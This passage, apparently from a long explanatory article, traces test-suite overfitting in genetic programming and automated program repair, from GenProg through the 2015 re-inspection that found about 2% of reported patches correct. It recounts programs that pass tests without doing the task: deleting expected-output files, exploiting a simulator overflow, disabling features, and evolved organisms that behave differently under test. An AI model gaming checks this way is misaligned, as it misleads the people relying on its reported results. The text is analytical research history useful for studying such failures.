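# Test-suite overfitting in genetic programming and automated program repair

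## How programs are bred and repaired against tests

Test-suite overfitting occurs when a program written or repaired by automated search passes every test used in the search but does the wrong thing on other inputs, or does nothing useful. Researchers encountered the problem in genetic programming, which breeds programs by roughly imitating natural selection, and again in automated program repair, which has used similar searches since 2009 to fix bugs in existing software. It also arises when language models edit code until the tests pass.

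In all of these settings, a test suite is a finite set of inputs, each with a check on the program's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A careful programmer might test a few dozen of them, and the tests give the search no information about the rest.

### Breeding programs

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things that a user of genetic programming must specify: the variables and constants a program may contain, the functions that may combine them, a fitness measure, some parameters for the run, and a rule for stopping. The fitness measure defines what the user wants the program to do. It is usually based on a list of fitness cases, each pairing an input with its desired output.

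Helmuth (2015), in *General Program Synthesis from Examples Using Genetic Programming with Parent Selection*, describes a standard version. For a numerical problem, the error of a program p on one fitness case is the distance between its output p(x) and the desired output y. The fitness of the program is the sum over all cases:

total error(p) = Σ |p(x) − y|

A total error of zero means that the program gets every fitness case right. The run then goes as follows.

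1. Generate a population of random programs (1,000 of them in Helmuth's experiments).
2. Run every program on every fitness case and record the errors.
3. Select parents. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a handful of programs at random, seven in Helmuth's runs, and takes the one with the lowest total error. It repeats the draw for each parent it needs.
4. Make children. Crossover copies some instructions from one parent and some from another; mutation swaps a few instructions for random ones.
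5. Replace the old population with the children and return to step 2, until a program reaches zero error or the run hits its limit on generations.

Nobody reads the programs during this loop. Helmuth notes that a program can trivially reach zero error by memorising the examples, and that such a program would probably be useless. He therefore withholds a second set of cases from the search and counts a program as a solution only if it gets those right too.

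### GenProg

Evolving a large program from nothing is very hard. Repair starts from a program that already does most of its job, which made genetic programming practical for real software. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. Their tool, GenProg, became the standard example of generate-and-validate repair, which proposes many candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and keeps one that passes.

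*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of GenProg, which takes a C program and two groups of tests. The positive tests, which already pass, represent behaviour that the patch must preserve, and the negative tests, which fail, represent the bug.

GenProg first records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1.0, a statement that both passing and failing tests reach gets 0.1, and a statement that no test reaches gets zero, so GenProg never edits it. To make a variant, GenProg picks a statement at random according to these weights. It then deletes the statement, inserts another in front of it, or replaces it with another, with equal probability. It copies the new code from other statements in the same program, using only those that some test executes and whose variables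 exist at the new location. The technique assumes that copying and rearranging existing code can fix certain bugs. In *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist*, Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus (2014) call this assumption critical. GenProg works on whole statements, so it can't turn a `<` into a `<=` unless a statement with the right comparison already exists elsewhere in the program.

Each member of the population is a list of such edits. Crossover joins the lists of two parents and drops each edit with probability one half. The score of a variant P is a weighted count of passed tests, which Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, a journal paper also of 2012, write as

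fitness(P) = W₊ × (positive tests passed) + W₋ × (negative tests passed)

The journal paper sets W₊ to 1 and W₋ to 10, while the systematic study gives a negative test twice the weight of a positive one. Running a full suite is slow, so the systematic study scores most variants on all the negative tests and a small random sample of the positive ones. It runs the full suite only on variants that pass every test in the sample. The search stops when a variant passes every test in the suite, or when it runs out of time or generations.

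A clean-up step can follow. GenProg goes through the edits in the successful variant and discards every one whose removal changes no test result. This makes the patch short enough to read, but it also removes any edit that mattered only on untested inputs.

The positive tests are very important in this scheme, as an example in the journal paper shows. A small web server, nullhttpd, crashes when an attacker sends a request with a negative length. The negative test sends such a request and checks whether the server is still running. A variant that ignores all requests passes that test, but it fails a positive test that fetches a page and compares it with the expected text. If no test fetches a page, the fitness function does not penalize variants that stop serving pages.

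The journal paper used one negative test and two to six positive ones in most of its experiments. One accepted patch, for an integer overflow in the PHP interpreter, disabled single-character replacement in strings and returned the string unchanged. Le Goues and colleagues defended this as a legitimate response to a security hole, but granted that it could do harm in other settings. Their defence is fair for an emergency measure but less convincing as a reason to call the patch a repair. The patch does, however, meet the paper's definition of a repair, which is any change that makes the program pass its tests.

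### Cheaper searches with the same finish line

Two later tools kept GenProg's general scheme and changed the search. RSRepair replaces the genetic search with random single edits, runs the most informative tests first, and abandons a candidate at its first failure. Its developers also published it as TrpAutoRepair, the name some later experiments use. *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (Qi, Mao and colleagues, 2014) compared RSRepair with GenProg on 24 bugs and found that random search needed fewer trials and test runs for 23 of them.

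That result is a problem for the evolutionary account, but it has a plausible explanation. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that most of the bugs in GenProg's benchmark come with a single failing test. For these bugs, the unpatched program already passes every other test, so only a patch that passes them all can score higher. Selection has almost nothing to act on because partial fixes earn no extra score.

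*Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair* (Weimer, Fry and Forrest, 2013) introduces AE, which also removes the randomness. AE goes through all single deletions and insertions in a fixed order, starting with the most suspicious statements. It skips an edit if a quick analysis shows that the resulting program would behave identically to one already tried, for instance because the inserted statement assigns a variable that is never read afterwards. It also runs the test that the most candidates have failed so far first. Of 105 bugs, AE patched 53 and GenProg 55. On the bugs that both patched, AE needed an order of magnitude fewer runs of the test suite. AE still accepts the first candidate that passes every test.

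Other tools translate the tests or a specification into logical constraints and use a solver to construct a patch that satisfies them. The patch is guaranteed to be correct only with respect to those constraints, so it can also overfit if they come from too few tests.

### Three programs that pass the same tests

A toy case shows how little it takes. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its programmer has typed `!=` where `>` belongs:

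```
if a != b: return a
return b
```

The suite has three tests: (2, 5) should give 5, (1, 9) should give 9, and (4, 4) should give 4. The faulty function fails two of them. Here are three programs that pass all three tests, with their outputs on one input that is not in the suite.

| Program | (2, 5) | (1, 9) | (4, 4) | Untested: (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if a > b return a, otherwise return b | 5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
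| if a is 2 return 5, if a is 1 return 9, otherwise return 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| return b | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The top program is correct. The middle one hard-codes the expected outputs. The bottom one is missing a branch that no test needs, and GenProg would find this version. Only the failing tests reach `return a`, so that statement gets the highest weight, and deleting it leaves a function that always returns b. The correct program is outside GenProg's search space (the set of all patches it can produce) because no statement in the function contains a `>` to copy.

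The faulty function gave the right answer on (7, 3) but was wrong whenever b was larger than a. The patched function is instead wrong whenever a is larger, and no test covers those inputs.

All three programs are plausible patches, meaning they pass every test in the suite used to accept them. Only the top one is also a correct patch, which behaves as intended on all relevant inputs, tested or not. The other two are overfitting patches, which are plausible but not correct.

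Experimenters usually detect an overfitting patch with held-out tests, which they keep from the search and use only to judge its result. Here the input (7, 3) would expose `return b`, but (3, 8) would not, because `return b` gives the right answer for it. Failing a valid held-out test therefore proves that a plausible patch overfits. Passing every held-out test is only weak evidence that the patch is correct, and how weak depends on how the held-out inputs differ from those used in the search.

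Held-out tests also need an oracle, which is whatever decides the right output for an input. The oracle can be an assertion in a test, a written specification, a reference program or a person. Helmuth suggests that a company modernising old software could use the old program as the oracle for the new one. This works less well in repair, because the old program contains the bug.

The people building repair tools knew about the gap. The AE paper's formal definition of an ideal repair requires the patched program to pass every future test that the original would have passed and every future test for the same bug, though the tool never sees these tests. Weimer and colleagues add that a poor repair will appear to succeed if the test suite is inadequate. *Program Repair without Regret* (2013) warned that a repair may unpredictably change correct behaviour that the positive tests don't cover. Nobody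 had yet measured at any scale how often this happened.

### How far the comparison with machine learning goes

The word "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely but do badly on new ones. Smith, Barr and colleagues explicitly apply the idea to repair in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease*. They treat the tests given to the tool as training data and the held-out tests as evaluation data, so a patch overfits when it passes the tests given to the tool but fails some of the held-out ones.

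The comparison is useful but can mislead, because an overfitted patch can be simpler than the correct program. People tend to imagine an overfitted model as too complicated, like a curve that bends through every data point. The middle program in the table fits that picture, but GenProg can rarely build a program like it because it only moves existing statements around. The journal paper also reports preliminary evidence from held-out inputs that GenProg's patches were not fragile memorisations. However, `return b` memorises nothing and is shorter than the correct program. A patch that doesn't memorise the tests may therefore still pass them by deleting code, and a preference for short patches won't prevent this.

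Unlike a trained model in the ordinary case, a candidate program may also be able to interfere with its own evaluation. A trained model ordinarily returns a prediction, and separate code compares it with the right answer. A candidate program executes under a test harness, the scripts that run the tests and turn their results into a verdict, and it may be able to delete a file that the harness reads or end the process before the comparison happens. Le Goues and colleagues recommend in the journal paper that tests be run in a virtual machine or similar sandbox, which protects the computer but not the verdict if the expected outputs are in the sandbox with the program.

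Some checks are so weak that a program can pass them without tampering. Qi and colleagues (2015) call an acceptance check a weak proxy when it tests for something less than correct output. Their example is a script that checks only whether the program finished with exit code zero, which conventionally means "no error". A program that exits immediately with that code passes, whatever it was supposed to compute. Holding back more inputs doesn't help if the same script checks the results.

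### Fifty-five bugs out of 105

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues made automated program repair well known with a 2012 systematic study subtitled "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each". They searched the version histories of eight open-source C programs, including PHP, Python and the network analyser Wireshark, for revisions at which a previously failing test began to pass. Such a change meant that a developer had cared enough to fix something. The search produced 105 defects in 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests.

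The researchers ran ten GenProg searches in parallel for each defect on rented Amazon machines, for at most twelve hours. GenProg found a patch that passed the tests for 55 defects, in 96 minutes on average. The searches cost $403 in total, including those that failed, or $7.32 per patched defect (rounded to $8 in the paper's subtitle). For comparison, the paper cites an online backup company that paid outsiders an average of $17 for each non-trivial fix, and an IBM estimate of $25 for a defect caught during coding. A lead engineer on Mozilla's browser engine called the price "incredibly cheap", provided that the tool did as well on Mozilla's code and produced the right fix.

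GenProg's searches, run to completion, produced 318 distinct patches, but Le Goues and colleagues could not say in general whether the patches were correct. They compared patches for two defects in detail with the developers' own fixes, judged both functionally equivalent, and left a study of patch quality to future work. One of the two shows that deleting code can be a legitimate fix. Some Python tests failed over whether the year "70" meant 1970, and GenProg removed the same 17 lines of special handling that the developers had removed. Le Goues and colleagues also wrote that developers must inspect and validate the tool's patches before using them.

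The work won a bronze medal in the 2012 "Humies", a competition for results from evolutionary computing that rival human work. SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014) repeated the figures of 55 repairs and $7.32 but did not mention patch quality. Le Goues (2013) wrote in her dissertation that general automated repair had been unheard of in 2009 and now filled several sessions at the leading software engineering conferences. Readers mostly took 55 to be the number of bugs repaired until 2015, when Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches and rejected nearly all of them.

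## Early reports of programs that passed without doing the task

Well before anyone counted worthless repairs that passed their tests, researchers told stories about them. Three stories, all involving GenProg, became standard examples: a sorting program that outputs nothing, a program that deletes the file holding the right answers, and a web server that stops accepting certain requests. Weimer (2013) described all three in the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, among the lessons learned from building the tool. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, retells two of them. Weimer co-wrote it, so the retelling is not independent confirmation.

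The reports describe different ways a program can pass its tests without doing the task. It can drop behaviour that the tests don't check, interfere with the comparison between its output and the right answer, or give right answers only on the tested inputs.

### Removing behaviour

The web server story, which again involves the small server nullhttpd, is the best documented of the three. The fault is in the function that reads POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. (GET requests only fetch something.) The function does not check the length that the sender declares, so an attacker can declare a negative length and write into arbitrary parts of memory. GenProg's task was to fix this fault and keep the server working.

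In 2009 Weimer and colleagues gave GenProg one test that attacked a web server and six tests of the server's normal service. Five of the six sent GET requests, and the other sent a POST request. GenProg's patch routed POST data through a different function in the server, which already checked that the length was positive before writing. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the POST test, the patch disabled POST, and the server answered every such request with a "bad request" error. The five remaining tests of normal service still passed because none of them used POST.

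Weimer's slide presents the same tests and outcomes in the opposite order. On "Day 1" the server has five tests and GenProg removes POST, then adding a sixth test leads to a good repair. The slide seems to describe a surprise that led the team to add a test, while the paper describes a test left out on purpose. Both accounts may be true, since the team could easily have been surprised first and then repeated the episode as an experiment. The paper's version is better evidence because it compares the same tool on the same bug with and without a single test, but it describes only one repair from the smaller suite and doesn't give the number of runs.

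Weimer and colleagues considered losing POST "not unreasonable" as a quick fix, and safer than the common practice of switching a server to read-only mode. But GenProg reports both patches as passing every test, so an administrator can't tell from that result which one will break the site's forms.

Two other repairs in the 2009 paper removed features, although no one had withheld a test. The program indent, which reformats source code, had an infinite loop in the code that handles comments. GenProg removed support for traditional C comments, leaving only the newer C++ style. The five positive tests were random inputs that didn't trigger the fault. A test that reformatted an ordinary commented C file and compared the result would have caught the loss. The Tetris game atris overflowed a buffer while building the path to the player's preferences file. GenProg deleted the statement that built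 the path, so every player got the default settings. The patch passed two hand-written tests, so neither can have depended on a player's own preferences.

Weimer and colleagues wrote that their technique, GenProg, "aggressively prunes functionality" that no test covers. It does this because deletion is one of its basic edits, and deleting the code that crashes often removes the crash.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in sorted order. The patched program always output an empty list, which passed because it had no items to be out of order.

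A correct sort has to meet two conditions:

1. No item in the output is larger than the item after it.
2. The output contains exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times.

The laboratory's tests covered only condition 1, that the output is in order. Checking the output's length as well would not have been enough, because a program that returns three zeros for (3, 1, 2) would still pass. Testing condition 2 alone would not have been enough either, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. A test that compared the output for (3, 1, 2) with the exact answer, (1, 2, 3), would have rejected all of these programs. Order is a weak proxy for correct sorting, and checking it on a thousand more lists would not have exposed the empty output. Weimer notes only that more tests gave a better repair.

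This story is poorly documented. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2013 talk, but Weimer's published text for it is three pages long and contains none of the anecdotes. In it, Weimer offers a frank discussion of mistakes, "time permitting". The story appears in a few lines on a slide, which has "empty set" where the later account has "empty list", a minor difference. Neither account includes the faulty program, the patch or the number of tests.

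### Defeating the comparison

The file-deletion story comes from work in which GenProg edited compiled or assembly code instead of C source. As Weimer tells it, the tests compared the program's output file with a trusted file containing the correct output. GenProg's fix deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Presumably the comparison counted two missing files as a match.

Lehman and colleagues give a different version, in which the score depended on how close a program's output came to target outputs stored in several text files. After some generations, many programs with perfect scores appeared at once. Someone inspected them and found they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to that program and every other candidate.

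In Weimer's version, the patch that passes is the one that deletes the file, so a careful reader would find the deletion in it. In the later version, a program with no file-deleting code also gets a perfect score, and a reader could read every line of its patch without finding the cause. In their 2009 paper, Weimer and colleagues assumed that each candidate's score is independent of the others, which allowed them to propose scoring candidates in parallel. That assumption fails when any candidate can delete a file they all share. They did warn in the same paper that a variant might in theory delete every file on the system.

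For this story, Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), in which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer repaired Java byte code and x86 assembly programs. That fits the slide's label, "binary / assembly repairs", and would date the incident to about 2010.

The remedy is to keep the expected outputs where the program cannot write and to count a missing file as a failure. More test inputs would not have helped if their expected outputs were also in files that the program could delete. According to Weimer, GenProg begins with a "sanity check" that the unpatched program passes the ordinary tests and fails the ones for the bug. Repeating this check after the search would have been easy, and it would have exposed the deletion in the later version of the story, because the unpatched program would by then have passed the tests for the bug too.

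A similar problem had appeared in genetic programming more than a decade earlier. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator scored each program, partly on the stress that the landing put on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected a long search but got programs with nearly perfect scores almost immediately. These programs braked with a force too large for the simulator to store, so it sometimes recorded the force as zero. A check that the recorded force was large enough to stop a heavy aircraft would have rejected them.

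Weimer lists several smaller incidents. Some programs slept forever, which kept them under a limit on processor time that was meant to catch infinite loops. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. A mismatch between two layers of test scripts for PHP made crashes count as passes. Other incidents were only a nuisance, such as programs that sent the developers so many emails that Amazon suspected a spammer.

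He concluded that a test should not be trusted until someone has checked whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. The sorting check fails this screen, as does a test that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds or to leave some forbidden text out of its output. The screen requires no knowledge of the right output, but it catches only crude failures. The five GET tests for nullhttpd would probably pass it, since an empty program serves no pages, yet they allowed GenProg to remove POST handling.

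Weimer also proposed a formula in which the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a search can find a correct patch under weak tests by luck or because its edits happen to favour such patches. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) repeated the underlying point in the title of their talk, *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*, which they gave when the International Conference on Software Engineering honoured their 2009 paper as its most influential of that year.

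### Answering only the tested inputs

The usual example of special-casing in program repair comes from Weimer and colleagues, who describe a small program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its one failing test expects 55 for the inputs 0 and 55. A program that just prints the second number passes this test, but given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. The researchers wrote this shortcut themselves, and the patch that GenProg found was correct.

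None of the incidents in Weimer's talk involves a patch that checks for the tested inputs. This would be expected from a tool that mostly rearranges existing statements, a restriction language models don't have.

Lehman and colleagues report a case from research on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, his system ran the mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

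Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

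Testing a program on new inputs is the standard remedy for special-casing, but here it only partly worked. It works best when a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Weimer and colleagues assume this of the programs they repair, and suggest running the tests several times when the assumption fails.

Programs can sometimes pass by exploiting the order of the tests. In another experiment in the collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were edible and which were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated. The successful networks ignored nearly everything about the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

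### Why the stories give no rate

One reliable case shows that a tool can pass its tests in a particular way without doing the task, and anyone who writes tests can use that knowledge. Estimating how often this happens requires counting all the accepted patches, including the unremarkable ones, and Weimer gives no such count for his incidents.

The 2018 collection doesn't provide one either. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" selection. They conclude from the number and variety of the stories that such surprises are common. That inference is weak, because researchers whose experiments went as planned had nothing to send in. The collection's claim to be fact-checked also deserves some caution, because its account of the deleted files differs from a co-author's slide.

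Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and omit earlier failures, so many incidents are never published. They suggest a survey of practitioners as a better measure, but even a survey would miss failures that nobody noticed. A sudden run of perfect scores prompts someone to look at the programs, but a patch that breaks one rarely used option can easily be counted as a success.

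## Manual inspection of patches reported as fixes

The 2015 paper by Qi and colleagues originally presented a new repair algorithm, as co-author Fan Long recounted in the notice for a talk ten years later. In response to reviewers' comments, it became a study of whether the patches in earlier papers worked.

The study was possible because the developers of GenProg, RSRepair and AE had put their patches online, and the GenProg team had also published its tests, scripts and harness. The study excludes another repair tool, PAR, because its developers never supplied their patches despite repeated requests.

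Qi and colleagues applied each patch to the faulty program, recompiled it, ran it on the test suite's inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They call a patch plausible only if all of those outputs are correct, regardless of whether it passed the test scripts. They then read every plausible patch alongside the surrounding code to decide whether it fixed the defect.

The inspection covered all 414 patches in GenProg's published archive, which came from ten runs per defect. It also covered the first five patches RSRepair produced for each of its 24 defects and the single patch AE produced for each of 54 defects (the AE paper counts 53).

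| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 588 patches, 12 (about 2%) were correct. Overfitting explains only some of the failures. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave wrong outputs on inputs already in the test suite. The other 110 gave the right outputs on those inputs, but only 5 of them were correct patches. Overfitting accounts for the remaining 105 failures.

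### Wrong outputs that counted as passes

The 304 patches passed because of two faults in the checking, one in the tests for libtiff (a library and set of tools for TIFF images) and one in the tests for PHP.

Of the 78 libtiff test scripts, 73 ran an image tool on a file and checked only the tool's exit code. A patched tool could pass these tests while writing a ruined image, or no image, as long as it reported no error. GenProg's archive contained 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them produced wrong output on the test images.

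The PHP fault is stranger. PHP is a language interpreter, and its developers wrote their test script in PHP. GenProg's harness ran that script with the patched interpreter when it should have used a standard copy, so a patch could change the behaviour of the program that was grading it. The harness then looked only at the upper eight bits of the number that the operating system returned, and ignored the lower bits, where a crash would show. It therefore accepted a patch in three situations:

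- every test passed;
- a test failed, but the patched interpreter made the script exit with code zero anyway;
- the patched interpreter crashed while running the script.

The slides for the conference talk *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (2015) show one accepted patch that reduced PHP's main function to a command to exit with code zero, leaving an interpreter that can't run any program. Weimer had mentioned in 2013 that a mismatch between layers of PHP test scripts made crashes count as passes, and this may well be the fault that led to the patch being accepted.

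The published figures for PHP conflict. Qi and colleagues first write that 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible and the other 167 were not, but they later write that 138 of the 167 were implausible. The first statement must be right, because 167 implausible PHP patches and 137 implausible libtiff patches add up to 304, the total for GenProg. Every implausible GenProg patch was therefore for PHP or libtiff. The same is true of AE, and 70 of the 76 implausible RSRepair patches were for libtiff. RSRepair and AE had inherited GenProg's testing scripts.

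The label "implausible" is debatable for the libtiff patches. As Qi and colleagues understood it, libtiff's own developers had written the test scripts, so GenProg did pass the tests it was given. Checking only the exit code may be enough for a developer who also looks at the output image. This defence does not apply to the PHP patches, because the GenProg team had written the harness. The dispute affects only how many patches count as having passed their tests, since a libtiff tool that writes the wrong image is broken under either definition.

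### Reading the patches that survived

GenProg's five correct patches fix two defects. Three remove Python's special handling of two-digit years, the deletion that Le Goues and colleagues had already found to match the developers' own. The other two remove an obsolete check from PHP. RSRepair and AE also fixed both defects by deletion. AE's third correct patch is the only one in the study that adds code. It fixes a bug that made PHP misread some web addresses containing question marks. AE copied an existing `if` statement to just after an assignment, where it has the same effect as a block that the developers had added just before that assignment.

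For each plausible patch they judged incorrect, the researchers wrote a new test that the patch fails and confirmed that the developers' fixed version passes it. These negative verdicts are much stronger than a reader's opinion because anyone can run the test and see the wrong output. A verdict of "correct" has no equivalent check and depends on an argument that two pieces of code behave identically. The counterexamples also matter because the inspectors had a stake in the verdicts. Long and Rinard were developing competing repair tools, SPR and Prophet, and evaluating them on the same defects.

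Qi and colleagues concede that correctness can be hard to determine or even define, but maintain that it was clear for every defect they considered. This is easier to accept for the patches they judged incorrect than for those they judged correct. By their own count, 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes to what the program does, rather than bugs. For example, the old Python code for two-digit years worked, but the developers decided to drop the feature. A patch that also drops it is "correct" in the sense that it matches their decision, which a repair tool could know about only through the tests.

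Qi and colleagues also examined the patches in GenProg's two earliest papers, from 2009, in a fuller version of the study that Qi submitted as his master's thesis. The patches for nine of the 11 defects were wrong. The two programs with correct patches were motivating examples of fewer than 30 lines. The patch for uniq, a tool that filters out repeated lines, made it treat every input file as empty. It passed because the test scripts checked only the exit code. One patch for look, which searches a sorted file for lines with a given beginning, made it exit immediately without printing anything. It passed even when outputs were compared, because the correct output for every test was empty.

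The thesis also corrects an earlier account of the patch for indent, a code formatter. Weimer and colleagues had reported that the patched version lost support for traditional C comments, but Qi and colleagues found no such comment that it mishandled. In many cases, however, it stopped after reading an opening brace and cut off the rest of the file, which is considerably worse for a formatter. Weimer and colleagues, who built GenProg, had evidently misread one of its short patches.

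One verdict in the thesis, on a patch for the web server nullhttpd, seems harsh. The thesis reviews the patch that rejects all POST requests but doesn't mention a better one that Weimer and colleagues had also reported, which GenProg found when it had a POST test.

### Patches that delete functionality

Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44, and 22 of AE's 27. It was not always obvious from a patch's text, since several edits in GenProg's output could together amount to one deletion. AE's check for equivalent patches was too shallow to detect it.

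GenProg's 110 patches cover only 18 defects, and ten runs on one defect can easily produce ten versions of the same deletion. The group's talk slides give a fairer count by defect, in which deletion still accounts for 14 of 18 defects for GenProg, 8 of 10 for RSRepair and 22 of 27 for AE.

The usual cause was a feature that only the failing test used. Deleting the feature made that test pass, and no other test noticed the loss. Some of the results were dangerous:

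- libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow, which sometimes rejected valid input. The patches removed the check. This brought back a known vulnerability from an earlier version, through which a remote attacker could run code of their choice.
- fbc, a BASIC compiler, had an overly cautious check against writing past the end of a buffer. The patches removed that too, and the overflow became possible.
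- gzip mishandled one case of decompression. The patched program could no longer decompress "non-zero files", which presumably means any file that isn't empty.

In the libtiff and fbc cases, the test suite covered a case where the check fired by mistake but none where it fired correctly. The suite had been good enough for human programmers, who would not normally conclude from a misfiring overflow check that the program didn't need one.

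A few deletions were less harmful. Patches for Wireshark and PHP stopped the programs from releasing some memory. This typically causes a leak but avoids a crash, and human developers sometimes use the same workaround. Three other Wireshark "defects" existed only because someone had committed the code with a debugging option switched on.

These findings led the group to build Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali ranks statements by how many failing tests execute them, and breaks ties in favour of statements that more of the passing tests avoid. It takes the top 500 and tries three kinds of change in order:

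1. force an `if` condition to be always true or always false;
2. insert a `return` before a statement;
3. delete a statement.

Kali accepts a patch that gives correct outputs on the whole suite. Its search involved fewer than 1,700 candidates for each defect that had a plausible patch from any tool. Successful searches usually took tens of minutes. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three. Two were the Python and PHP deletions that the other tools had found. The third fixed a defect in which PHP returned nothing when it joined an empty string to a non-empty one. Kali made the program take the branch for non-empty strings, which happens to handle the empty one correctly too. The developers instead rewrote the other branch to handle it correctly.

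Kali thus equalled AE and slightly beat GenProg, although it is not a repair tool in the ordinary sense. The comparison of plausible patches somewhat favours Kali. It searched with corrected scripts until a patch gave the right outputs, whereas GenProg and AE stopped as soon as the faulty harness accepted a patch. They might have found more plausible patches if they had continued. Kali also had some human help. Qi and colleagues rejected seven libtiff patches by inspecting the outputs themselves, because part of a libtiff image file varies from run to run and even the corrected scripts could not compare whole files.

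The inspectors recommend Kali for finding bugs rather than fixing them, because a deletion that makes a failing test pass often points to the faulty code. By their classification, 13 of Kali's 24 incorrect patches changed the same line as the developers' fix, five more changed the same function, and another five changed code that the fix depended on. Only one, which removed error handling that another program had generated, seemed useless. They count the gzip patch as a near miss, although it was 119 lines away from the developers' change. The idea is reasonable, but the inspectors classified the patches themselves and did not test whether such patches help programmers find bugs faster.

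### Running GenProg again with better tests

Qi and colleagues tested whether GenProg would produce correct patches if it had better tests. They corrected the PHP harness and strengthened the 73 libtiff scripts to compare image data as well as exit codes. They also added the new tests that had exposed the plausible but incorrect patches. Then they repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

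GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, one in libtiff and one in the web server lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but wrong. The researchers wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches.

They summarise this as "Stronger Test Suites Don't Help", which is true if "help" means producing more correct patches. For a software maintainer, having no patch is much better than having one that reopens a security hole, and the stronger tests did achieve that. But the researchers wrote those tests after seeing the bad patches, and aimed each test at a particular failure. A project's developers would have to anticipate the failures, and the 13 new patches show how easily a search can produce one that nobody anticipated.

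The group offers two explanations for the lack of correct patches. GenProg's search space may not contain any for these defects, or the search may be too inefficient to reach them. The evidence favours the first explanation. SPR's larger space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space. Better tests can reject incorrect patches but can't add correct ones to the search space, so the reruns provide little evidence about how a tool with a richer space would respond to better tests.

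### The GenProg team's response

The two groups seem to have been on friendly terms. Qi and colleagues thank Weimer for his comments on a draft, and report that the GenProg team knew about the errors and was working on them. By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the GenProg team had fixed the error that let a crash count as a pass, but the patched interpreter was still running the PHP tests and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

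The team responds on the web page for its enlarged benchmark, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. The researchers explain that they relied heavily on the original developers' tests because they lacked the knowledge to work out what each program was meant to do. They accept that some of the suites are inadequate for "strong claims about correctness" and call libtiff's "particularly weak". They say they are "particularly grateful" to Qi and colleagues, and they link to the MIT group's alternative harnesses. They also link to a 2017 note, *Clarifications on the Construction and Use of the ManyBugs Benchmark*, which includes results with other harnesses. The baseline results on the page still come from the team's harnesses.

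This is a fair account of the libtiff problem, and it concedes the main point. It does not mention the PHP fault, which reliance on the developers' tests does not explain. In *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, the paper behind the page, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues list "a deterministic method for assessing if those defects have been repaired" as one requirement for a repair benchmark. An exit code is deterministic, but the hard part of the requirement is establishing that a defect has been repaired.

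The ManyBugs benchmark makes inspection easier. Each defect generally comes with the faulty file, the developers' corrected file and a list of the differences (Le Goues, 2014, *ManyBugs/README*), so anyone can compare a tool's patch with the human one. A script also lets readers run each test separately.

### The same inspection on Java programs

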